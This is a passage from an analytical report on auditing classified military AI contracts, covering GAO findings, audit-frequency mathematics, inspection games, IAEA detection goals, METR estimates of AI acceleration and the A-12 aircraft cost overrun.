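Costs can still give a technical auditor clues. A computing bill twice as large as expected might mean that the contractor had to retrain the model after a failure it never reported. But a cost auditor would need to know how much computing a training run should take and have some reason to tell a technical colleague about the discrepancy.

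Even this limited check largely disappears when the government pays a fixed amount, as it does under the four AI awards of 2025. The price does not depend on the hours worked, so auditors have less reason to examine the timesheets.

### No binding standard

An audit finding can be no firmer than the standard behind it, as GAO's October 2026 review illustrates. GAO surveyed officials in 10 parts of the department about 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the department is building. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on KJZZ.

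Most of the officials said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. Four said their project requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the tenets encourage it. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally.

The last of these answers is the least alarming, because a competent team should find risks in a targeting aid. The four officials who did not report any risks may be more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, which could also explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring.

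Ten projects are too few to support an estimate for the whole department. If GAO had drawn them at random, three out of 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. GAO selected the projects instead, so even that range implies too much precision. The answers are useful because they show that some projects have such gaps, but they are the officials' own, and an examiner who read the monitoring plans might have found more gaps or fewer.

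GAO could not say that the four officials with unaligned requirements had broken a rule. The tenets come from Hicks's 2021 memo, and Czyz told NPR that "it's not a department instruction", only something the department has signalled that people should implement. A senior official can give binding orders in a memo, as Hicks did when she told the AI centre to set up the council, but the department treats the tenets as guidance.

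A programme manager who is short of time will satisfy the binding instructions first and get to the guidance if there is time left. A manager who skips a binding rule normally has to request an exception, which leaves a document for an auditor to find, while skipping guidance may leave no record. New leaders can also let guidance fall out of use without repealing it. After Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", a manager would have little reason to expect trouble for neglecting the 2021 memo.

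GAO argues that responsible AI practices speed up the department's adoption of AI rather than slow it, presumably because commanders are quicker to use a system whose limits they understand. That is plausible for a system that will be in service for years, but less convincing for a prototype whose manager has to show results by the end of the quarter.

The department's public position is stronger than its rules. CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a page on the department's AI website, states that the department develops and deploys only AI that is aligned with the ethical principles it adopted in 2020. The four officials' answers make it hard to believe that anybody checks this for every project, but they do not strictly disprove the claim, because the tenets grew out of those principles and are not identical to them.

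Guidance can become binding through the agreement with the contractor. If the programme office writes "the contractor shall log every error the model makes in service" into the requirements, the contractor must do it, and an auditor can check. The answer about requirements is probably the most important in the survey, because a tenet that never reaches the requirements gives the government little to enforce against the contractor.

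On 1 February 2022, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told officials to develop a department-wide AI policy. In an evaluation published in November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the directive and the instruction that would have contained the policy were still drafts that June. As a result, others in the department were unclear about what the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was responsible for. Representative Don Bacon made a similar complaint at a hearing in May 2025, saying the department had plenty of principles but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

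The rules that apply to a classified AI system today are therefore a patchwork:

| Rule | Status | What it means for a classified AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) and six tenets (2021) | Policy commitments and guidance | An auditor can report a departure but would struggle to call it a violation |
| National security memorandum on AI (October 2024) | Unclear | It set limits and minimum safeguards for AI in national security work |
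| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (2023 version) | Department directive, so binding on its components | Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons; it does not cover a model that summarises reports |
| Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 | Law, but the framework it requires is not due until June 2027 | It should eventually supply standards for performance, testing and security |
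| Classification and special access rules | Binding | They protect the secret and are indifferent to whether the model works |
| Requirements in the agreement | Binding on the contractor | They depend on what the programme office chose to write |

President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 came closest to a general set of rules for classified AI. The framework issued with it prohibited some uses and required agencies to assess, test and monitor high-impact ones. Biden had called for the memorandum in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, which GAO notes President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

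The memorandum is a separate presidential document, so rescinding the order did not automatically cancel it. Outsiders might not be able to tell if a President replaced it with a classified memorandum or if officials quietly stopped applying it, so an auditor who wanted to use it as a standard would first have to get the agency's lawyers to confirm that it still applies. The White House budget office has since issued new AI memoranda to agencies, but these do not replace it because the office's AI guidance excludes national security systems.

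### Findings that nobody acts on

GAO and the inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. Whether the department makes them is up to the department, and depends on whether anyone keeps asking about them.

In April 2026, GAO found that the Department of Defense had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. The department had finished more than half, so it had not abandoned the plan. But it had made its AI office responsible both for many of the tasks and for tracking their completion. With three people working on responsible AI, the office is unlikely to scrutinize its own delays closely.

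In October, GAO recommended that the department issue a charter for the council and deal with the staffing of the division that runs it. The department agreed with both recommendations. NPR reported that it had implemented neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, so it is almost no evidence of whether the department will act on them.

Older recommendations are better evidence, and their results are mixed. After a GAO report in March 2022, the department set up a yearly review of whether its AI strategy needs updating, and GAO accepted that this met the intent of its recommendation. That took until March 2024. The department agreed with a 2023 recommendation for department-wide guidance on buying AI, but GAO lists it as open and only partially addressed. Without such guidance, each programme office has to decide for itself what to require from an AI contractor.

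The department has left two further recommendations open for so long that GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering it to act on them. The first, which appears to date from the same March 2022 report, is to define who does what when the department's organisations collaborate on AI. The second comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found that the department could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills. It recommended putting a named organisation in charge of fixing this, with a timeline. Until this is fixed, the department will find it hard to assign an AI specialist to monitor a classified contract.

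Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in a letter of 21 September 2026 that agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance". Agencies can easily ignore such a letter. They would find it harder to ignore a condition on next year's budget, but to impose one, Congress would have to be willing to delay a programme it may also like.

The Department of War (DoW) Office of Inspector General has chosen a different method, a follow-up evaluation of the department's open AI recommendations. It announced the evaluation on 29 June 2026 in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The announcement lists five earlier reports, including the 2024 evaluation that found the AI policy still in draft, so at least one of that evaluation's recommendations was presumably open 19 months later. The announcement does not identify the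 open recommendations, and the department may have issued the policy in the meantime.

Two of the five reports are mainly about quantum technologies. The remaining two are classified. In one, from August 2023, the inspector general evaluated how the department's intelligence agencies used human language technology (software that processes speech and text). The other, from February 2026, is a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, had integrated Maven.

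The inspector general announced the follow-up before it had any findings. Its stated aim is to establish the status of recommendations, and the evaluators plan to work at four government offices, though they may add other sites. A contractor's engineers might therefore play no part in it. If the original evaluators never asked about training data, a follow-up that confirms the department carried out all their recommendations will not reveal a problem with that data.

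### What secrecy hides about audits

The two classified reports show that the inspector general evaluates secret AI work. Outsiders know their titles and dates because a public memo happens to list them. An evaluation with a classified title, or one that nobody had reason to mention in public, could leave no public trace, so a missing public report does not mean that no audit took place.

A missing report is stronger evidence that no audit took place when audits usually leave public traces. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme was audited last year, then finds no sign of an audit. If 90% of such audits leave a public trace, the chance that one took place falls to about 9%. If 30% do, it falls only to about 41%. These percentages are invented, but the 30% figure is surely closer to the truth for special access programmes.

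A published title is also weak evidence of an audit's quality. "Integration of Maven" could describe a test of the system's errors on real imagery or a review of its training schedule for new users. The Secretary of Defense could also have narrowed the inspector general's work by using the power to direct sensitive audits.

The public evidence is firmer on the conditions under which auditors and testers work. Testers who have lost secure workspace will find it harder to read classified test reports, whatever the programme. Auditors on secret projects have no firmer department-wide rules than those on open projects, unless a classified instruction supplies them. Some classified programmes probably get extra attention that makes up for this, since they tend to be expensive and senior officials care about them. But the department would need cleared people who also understand AI to provide that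 attention, and according to GAO, it cannot say how many of its people understand AI.

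## How audit frequency affects the time a problem stays hidden

A problem can stay hidden for years in a classified AI programme even if auditors visit every year. How long it stays hidden depends on the time between audits and on the detection probability, the chance that a single audit finds an existing problem. More frequent audits shorten this time, but often by less than better audits would.

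### The expected delay

Suppose auditors visit every *T* months and a problem starts at a random moment between two visits. Each audit finds it with probability *p*, whatever happened at earlier audits. The next visit is half an interval away on average, so the problem lasts *T*/2 months before anyone has a chance to find it. Finding it takes 1/*p* audits on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Every audit after the first adds a full interval, so the mean delay is:

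*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

| Months between audits (*T*) | Detection probability (*p*) | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.5 | 18 months |
| 12 | 0.2 | 54 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 months |

If a yearly audit has a one in five chance of finding a problem, the problem stays hidden for an average of four and a half years. By comparison, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department runs for only two years, even after its extension. Detection times also vary widely. Auditors would find half of such problems within about 37 months, but would still miss a third after five audits and about a tenth after ten.

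Going from yearly to quarterly audits cuts the mean delay by three quarters whatever the value of *p*, because the delay is proportional to *T*. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts it by two thirds without any extra audits. A budget might cover either four quick audits a year that each find 20% of problems or one thorough audit that finds 80%. The mean delay is then 13.5 months with the quick audits and 9 months with the thorough one. This assumes that four times the work finds four times as many problems. If the thorough audit finds only 60%, its mean delay rises to 14 months, slightly longer than with the quick audits.

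### When every audit uses the same method

The formula assumes that each audit is a new chance to find the problem, which is often too optimistic. In the earlier example, a contractor trained its model on some of the test images. An auditor who reruns the accuracy test on the same test set will get 94% every year. For this problem *p* is zero, so neither yearly nor monthly audits would find it.

A good average detection rate can hide the fact that an audit method always misses certain kinds of problem. Suppose two methods each find half of all problems in a single audit. The first has an independent 50% chance of finding any given problem in each audit, so five audits would find about 97% of them. The second always finds certain kinds of problem and never finds the others, so it would still have found only 50% after five audits. The results of one audit cannot show which method the auditors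 have. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), a paper on combining payments with inspections, describes a similar limit in earlier economic models, where inspections can tell some types of agent apart but may be ineffective with others.

Repeating an audit can also add little because the evidence doesn't exist yet. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an agent who leaves evidence at random times while slacking, and an inspection finds the evidence only if it is already there. If evidence appears at a rate of 0.1 a month, a figure chosen here for illustration, an inspection after a year of slacking has about a 70% chance of finding it. If that inspection finds nothing, another one a week later has only about a 2% chance.

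The obvious remedy is to change the method. If one method detects half of all problems and a second detects the other half, auditors who alternate them each year will find every problem within two years, with a mean delay of 12 months. In the example, the auditor could compare the training files with the test images instead of rerunning the test. A second method helps only if it finds problems the first misses, so a new team with the same checklist may add little.

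### When audits deter a breach

Some problems are accidents, but a contractor may also break a rule on purpose because it expects to gain. Let *a* be the chance of an audit, *q* the chance that the audit detects the breach, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain. The breach does not pay if:

*aqF* ≥ *g*

Suppose a contractor could save $1 million by skipping a required test and would lose $10 million if auditors found out. If an audit has a 50% chance of detecting the skipped test, a 20% chance of being audited is enough to deter the contractor, because the expected loss (0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million) equals the $1 million saved. If an audit has only a 10% chance of detecting it, the contractor must be certain of being audited. Below 10%, scheduling more audits in the same period works only if each gives a fresh chance of detection. Otherwise, the government needs better auditors or a larger penalty.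 Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, trace research on this kind of deterrence back to Becker's 1968 work.

The relevant penalty is the one the contractor expects, which may be much smaller than the one in the agreement. A department that relies on the contractor's model every day might hesitate to cancel the work. If the contractor thinks the department will enforce the penalty only half the time, *F* is effectively 5, and the audit chance in the first case has to double to 0.4.

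The condition also treats the contractor as a single person weighing financial gains against penalties. An engineer who hides a failed test to protect a promotion has a different gain and a different penalty, and may never read the agreement. Penalties also can't deter a mistake the contractor doesn't know it is making, such as including test images in its training data, so auditors have to find these mistakes.

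### Scheduled and random audits

Regular audits find accidental problems sooner, on average, than randomly timed ones. If a visit is equally likely at every moment, with one every *T* months on average, the mean delay is *T*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a visit finds the problem. For yearly audits that always find the problem, the mean delay is 12 months, compared with 6 for regular audits. The delay is longer because random visits leave gaps of uneven length, and a problem is more likely to start in a long gap.

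A contractor can erase the advantage of regular audits by starting a breach just after a scheduled visit, which raises the mean delay to the same *T*/*p*. If it can also clean up just before the next visit, auditors may never find the breach. Varas and colleagues describe a milder form of this as "window dressing", in which a firm works hard before an announced inspection and relaxes afterwards.

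Mathematicians study auditing as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone who may want to break the rules is obeying them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) recounts that in the early versions by Dresher and Kuhn, the inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the inspections.

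Keeping count of visits matters even in a small example. Suppose auditors can make only one visit in two half-years and the contractor can commit one breach, which a visit in the same half-year always exposes. The contractor scores 1 for an undetected breach, −1 for a detected one and 0 for obeying the rules, and the auditors score the reverse. Let *x* be the chance that the auditors visit in the first half-year. A contractor that breaches in the first half-year has an expected score of (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*. A contractor that waits breaches safely in the second half-year if the visit has already happened and obeys the rules otherwise, so its expected score is *x*.

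The auditors do best by making the two equal, which gives *x* = 1/3, so they should save the visit for the second half-year two times out of three. The contractor still gains 1/3 on average, because one visit cannot cover two periods. If it lost 10 instead of 1 for a detected breach, both *x* and its average gain would fall to 1/12.

If the chance of a visit doesn't depend on past visits, a programme can't predict the next audit from the time since the last one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), which uses inspection scheduling as a worked example, calls such a plan "memoryless". An audit office could draw lots every month with a one in 12 chance of a visit. About 35% of years would then pass without an audit, so the office might also want a maximum gap between visits.

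Evidence from other fields suggests that people learn inspection schedules. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on a ban on selling hake. Inspectors monitored markets at high or low frequency and on predictable or unpredictable schedules. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable monitoring as under any other combination. More hiding makes a clean inspection record less reassuring, though it does not prove that vendors sold more fish.

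An unannounced inspection may surprise no one if its timing is predictable. Inspections of American nursing homes are typically unannounced but often come at predictable times. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern, so the extra effort probably went beyond paperwork.

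Economists use models of costly verification to study cases where an overseer can learn the truth only by paying for an inspection. According to Ball and Knoepfle, the best timing for inspections depends on the agent's main task. Predictable, evenly spaced inspections are the cheapest way to keep an agent working towards a breakthrough, such as a first working prototype, while random inspections are best for an agent who has to prevent a breakdown.

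The proposed explanation is that an inspection only matters if the project is still running when the inspectors arrive. Neglecting a fragile system may end the project early, so an agent planning such neglect cares mostly about the near future, and random timing always leaves some chance of a visit tomorrow. Neglecting a prototype delays the breakthrough and keeps the project going, so later inspections matter more. But if neglect rarely leaves evidence, even spacing is best in both cases, because a second visit soon after the first is mostly wasted. This could well apply to AI audits that are unlikely to detect neglect.

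Varas and colleagues draw a similar distinction, based on what the overseer wants. Random inspections give the best incentives, as with restaurant hygiene, while periodic reviews are better for learning about a hazard, as with aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. If both aims matter, the best policy in their model guarantees each firm a period without inspections after a visit. Inspectors then visit some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random times afterwards. But the incentive in the model comes from a firm's public reputation, and few people would hear about a bad audit of a classified programme. For the incentive to work there, the audit result would have to influence the officials who award the next agreement.

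For a classified AI system, one thorough scheduled audit a year with occasional surprise checks seems a sensible compromise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that periodic reviews are easier to plan, particularly when evaluators can reuse their access and security arrangements. This is a big advantage in a special access programme. A surprise check would require a team already on the access list and officials who do not warn the contractor.

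### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

If harm becomes irreversible after *C* months, the chance that at least one audit finds the problem within that time is a better guide than the mean delay. When the audits are independent and *C* is a multiple of *T*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*T*). If *C* is 12 months and *p* is 0.5, a yearly audit gives a 50% chance of finding the problem in time, and quarterly audits give 94%. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes inspection games, developed in the context of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that include such a deadline as well as false alarms and missed violations.

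The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sorts this material by how much more processing it would need before a state could use it in a weapon. A state can use plutonium or highly enriched uranium directly, but would have to enrich low enriched uranium further. Irradiated material, such as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, takes longer to convert because it contains substantial amounts of fission products.

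Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the agency's estimates of conversion time with the detection goals in the glossary of that period:

| Material | Time to make weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
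| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency used the goals to decide how often to inspect. It assumed that the state had already built the facilities it needed and tested the other parts of the bomb, so it counted time from when the material went missing. The goals could be longer in states where the agency had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

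Cochran thought the shortest conversion time was reasonable because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. But he found it puzzling that the detection goal for the same material was a month, since a state could finish the components weeks before an inspector arrived. He also argued that even timely detection would leave too little time for diplomacy. He noted that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

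The agency has also changed what it assesses, moving from a facility-level approach to integrated safeguards in about 2000 and a State-level concept in 2004 (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024). An AI overseer might similarly have to consider all of a contractor's work, since engineers could move a forbidden experiment to another project just before a visit.

The AI equivalent of conversion time would be the time between a problem starting and the government losing its chance to prevent the harm. This time varies greatly between problems. A thief might copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in hours, too quickly for audits at any realistic interval to stop the theft. A contractor might take six weeks to move a badly retrained model onto a classified network, so an audit before release would be in time, but a yearly one probably would not. Analysts who rely on a model may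 take a year or more to lose the skill of checking its answers, so a yearly audit could catch the decline.

These times are guesses, and AI overseers will find it harder to improve them than nuclear inspectors did. Cochran could check a 2005 estimate against a case from 1945 because the methods of working uranium metal were still similar enough to compare. A 60-year-old estimate of how long it takes to build an AI system would be useless because the methods change too quickly.

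Auditors could avoid some of the guesswork by tying audits to events, such as a retraining run or a move to a new network. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests combining such triggers with periodic reviews. It warns that the developer would have to report the trigger, and that the two sides may disagree about whether it justifies a new review. An agreement that names "any retraining" as a trigger would leave less to argue about than one that names "significant changes".

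### How far AI can change between audits

The faster AI develops, the more it can change between two audits. The closest outside look at the pace of development within a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026.

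The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The last year therefore contained about two years of progress at the old pace.

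To keep the amount of progress between audits the same as before, an overseer would have to cut a 12-month interval to six months. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would mean an interval of between about nine months and four. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An overseer who relied on the public version could have set too long an interval.

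The estimate has serious limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

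METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that if horizons doubled every 3.5 months, they would increase about tenfold a year, against 3.3-fold at the older rate of doubling every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. But METR's confidence interval for the second figure runs from five hours to 66, so even if the three-hour figure were exact, the increase could be less than twofold or more than twentyfold.

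The result also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A military user would presumably want a targeting aid to succeed far more often than that.

Critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that software scores the tasks automatically and that none involves other autonomous agents. METR acknowledges both limits. He also thinks the people who supplied the human completion times were a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks completed at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations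 of METR's chart predicted.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures but could not determine a precise growth rate. Those measures track new models, and a model left unchanged on a classified network does not improve when its developer trains a better one. A yearly audit may be enough for such a model. An overseer needs to know how often the contractor replaces or retrains it, because each change could make the last audit out of date.

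Those changes can come quickly. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The company apparently finished two of them during METR's review, which took about 11 weeks. Four reviews of that length would occupy a team for about 44 weeks of the year.

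## What the lead engineer knows and the overseer does not

A contractor's lead engineer has the most technical knowledge of an AI system and the most say over how the team builds it. The engineer usually learns about a problem before any overseer can, mostly by doing the work. Someone who picks the training images, reads the error logs and decides which faults to fix this month will know many things that no agreement required anyone to write down. An auditor may see the same system for two weeks a year, largely through documents. Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party has facts that matter to another party's decision and the second party lacks them.

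Suppose a contractor is building a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage. Five kinds of fact are likely to reach the lead engineer first:

| Subject | What the lead engineer might know | What the overseer might have |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70% of the images show desert roads, because the forest images arrived late | A requirement for "representative" imagery |
| Failed tests | The model did badly in an informal trial in fog | Results of the required tests, all in clear weather |
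| Deferred defects | It confuses fuel lorries with buses, and the team will repair this in the next version | A delivery certificate for the present version |
| Abilities beyond the specification | It can also follow individual people | A specification that mentions only vehicles |
| Power to change the system | Three engineers can replace the model on the live network, and one works for a subcontractor | An organisation chart |

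An overseer who has only the right-hand column will struggle to think of the questions that would bring out what the engineer knows. Nothing in the table involves deceit. The contractor may have met every requirement, and the engineer may be happy to explain all five points to anyone who asks.

The engineer doesn't know everything either, because nobody knows what a model can do beyond its specification until somebody tries it. Officials may also know things the engineer doesn't, such as where soldiers will use the system.

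### Formal and real authority

An overseer with every legal power can still end up approving whatever the engineer proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but will usually refrain if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The paper's examples include company boards and managers, and thesis advisers and students. Applying the theory to classified AI extends it beyond these cases, and it fits best when the overseer can refuse something, such as delivery or the next payment.

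In their model, two parties face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one project would be very bad for each party, so a person who has learned nothing prefers to do nothing. The overseer learns the merits of all the projects with probability *E*, and the engineer does so with probability *e*. An informed overseer picks her own favourite. If only the engineer is informed, she approves his recommendation, because any alternative she picked blindly might be much worse. The engineer's view therefore prevails with probability:

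(1 − *E*)*e*

If the overseer has a 10% chance of being informed and the engineer independently has a 90% chance, the probability that only the engineer is informed is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The overseer makes an informed choice 10% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

The 81% of cases in which the engineer prevails do harm only where the engineer and the overseer want different things. Let α be the share of her best possible result that the overseer gets when the engineer's preferred option goes ahead, and give that best result a value of 100. Her expected value is 100 × (*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α). If their interests coincide, α is 1 and she can expect 91, because she loses out only when neither of them is informed. If α is 0.5, she can expect 50.5, although the engineer prevails just as often. An engineer and an overseer will probably agree that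 the model should recognise lorries in fog. They may disagree about delaying delivery by three months to make sure it does, particularly if the engineer's bonus depends on the date.

More supervision can backfire. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an engineer who expects the overseer to overrule him has less reason to look for the best option. Suppose the overseer's chance of being informed is *E* and the engineer's is 1 − *E*, and let α be the chance that his preferred option is also her best one. If α is 0.8, raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the overseer's expected value from 74.8 to 70, even before counting the cost of her extra work. If α is 0.5, the same change raises it from 50.5 to 62.5, so close supervision is more worthwhile when their interests are further apart.

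Checking for known abuses is still worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with the monitoring of tax cheats and embezzlers, where both sides know in advance which conduct is wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Training a model on its test images is misconduct of this kind, while choosing between two promising designs is closer to the case they analyse.

The same paper gives a reason why an engineer might not volunteer information. Let β be the share of his best result that the engineer gets when the overseer's preferred option goes ahead. If the overseer has formal authority, the engineer gains from helping her learn only if β is greater than *e*, the probability that he is informed. An engineer who is informed 90% of the time would therefore need interests almost identical to hers before he gained from sharing, while one who is informed 40% of the time would share at a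 β of 0.5. So the best-informed engineers can have the least to gain from sharing what they know. The theory leaves out professional pride and a sense of duty, which presumably lead many engineers to speak up anyway.

An overseer who cannot judge the options still has some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if one option would be worse for her than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves he is not recommending it. For example, an official could refuse delivery until the engineer shows that the training files contain none of the test images. This works only if the official can check the proof and has thought of the danger beforehand.

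A subordinate also gains real authority when the superior has too much to follow, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors share the power to intervene. Overseers of classified programmes seem especially likely to have too much to follow, because few people have both the access and the expertise to do the job.

### When silence ought to give the answer away

In theory, an overseer can learn the truth without inspecting anything if the informed party can prove what it knows and the overseer assumes the worst about anything left out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result in separate 1981 papers, Milgrom's titled *Good News and Bad News*.

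Suppose five contractors have models with true accuracies of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The overseer knows these five figures but not which belongs to whom. If all five stay silent, she will assume the average, 79%, for each, so the three contractors above that figure do better by publishing their results. She then assumes 65% for each of the remaining two, so the contractor with 70% also publishes. The overseer now knows that the silent contractor has the worst model, although nobody was ordered to disclose anything.

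Ronald Dye's 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* shows that an overseer cannot assume missing evidence is unfavourable when it cannot tell whether the evidence exists. A contractor that reports no result for a night test may have failed it or may never have run it.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that a contractor has run the test, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every contractor that scores below about 33 can safely keep quiet. Half the silent contractors never ran the test and their models would score 50 on average, while the other half ran it and average about 17. The overseer's best guess for a silent contractor's score is therefore about 33, so a contractor that scored 20 looks better by staying silent. If she were 99% sure that the contractor had run the test, only scores below about 9 would stay hidden.

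A test that the agreement requires is much harder to hide than an informal trial, because the overseer knows that a result should exist. Much of what a lead engineer knows comes from informal trials, and secrecy keeps out the rivals and academics who might reveal that such trials are routine.

### Effort moves towards whatever overseers measure

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist because nobody had a reason to produce it. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) considers workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and the employer rewards the measurable ones, workers neglect the others. A stronger reward increases the neglect, so a flat wage can be better.

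An AI team might have 200 working hours left before delivery. It could spend them raising the model's score on the official test from 93% to 94%, or finding out why the model fails in fog. If the contractor earns $500,000 for the extra point and nothing for the explanation, the team will probably spend most of the hours on the score. The lead engineer then knows a little less about the fog problem than he would have, and the overseer receives an excellent score. An auditor who asks only for the score adds to the pressure to raise it.

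### The A-12 aircraft

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers, is a good test of these theories because investigators later questioned nearly everyone involved. It was a special access programme from the beginning. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract with a ceiling price of $4.777 billion. The companies had to pay any costs above that.

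The contractors met serious technical difficulties at a design review in August 1989 but did not report how these would affect cost and schedule, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The Navy's own cost analyst, Debbie D'Angelo, had already given a warning. She used the contractors' monthly cost reports to estimate the likely final cost for the programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld. A teaching case from IMA, a professional body for management accountants, puts her estimate in early 1989 at $4.575 billion, with a worst case of about $5 billion. Elberfeld reported $4.12 billion in February.

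D'Angelo's office made this easy for the manager by routinely putting the lowest estimate in the written report and leaving the analyst's higher figures for conversation. Her supervisor told investigators that this gave the manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". D'Angelo complained to the supervisor several times, but as far as she could tell, nothing happened.

Secrecy then kept other officials from checking. Tom Hafer, a budget analyst in the Pentagon comptroller's office, visited McDonnell Douglas in August 1989 and found no production under way and less than half the tooling finished. The programme office cited the special access rules and refused to send written answers to his questions, so he had to read the answers on site without taking notes. D'Angelo showed him cost data but was under orders not to discuss it, and she nodded slightly when he told her what he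 made of the figures.

Hafer's office drafted a warning that costs would exceed the ceiling by $500 million. The draft also forecast a delay of one year, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General, or two years, according to IMA and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). The comptroller withdrew the draft after the Secretary of the Navy and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, opposed it.

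Jo Ann Vines, a cost analyst from another Pentagon office, came closer still during a review of four aircraft programmes. She asked D'Angelo whether estimates existed besides the official ones. D'Angelo said yes, but she had instructions to provide only the official figures and didn't offer the others. Vines did not ask to see them, according to IMA. Unlike Dye, Vines now knew that the evidence existed, but she still needed to ask for it and to have the standing to insist.

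Betti's cost analysts got access to the programme only on 26 March 1990. Abba (2026) writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that secrecy had until then denied his office its routine oversight. His superior, Gary Christle, compared the contractors' monthly reports with data from earlier aircraft at a similar stage, and within a day or two projected that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The Inspector General said Christle had also found a delay of at least a year, but the Pentagon's research chief objected that the analysis had not assessed the schedule.

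Defense Secretary Dick Cheney did hear about the overrun, though in a weak form:

| Date in 1990 | What reached Betti or Cheney |
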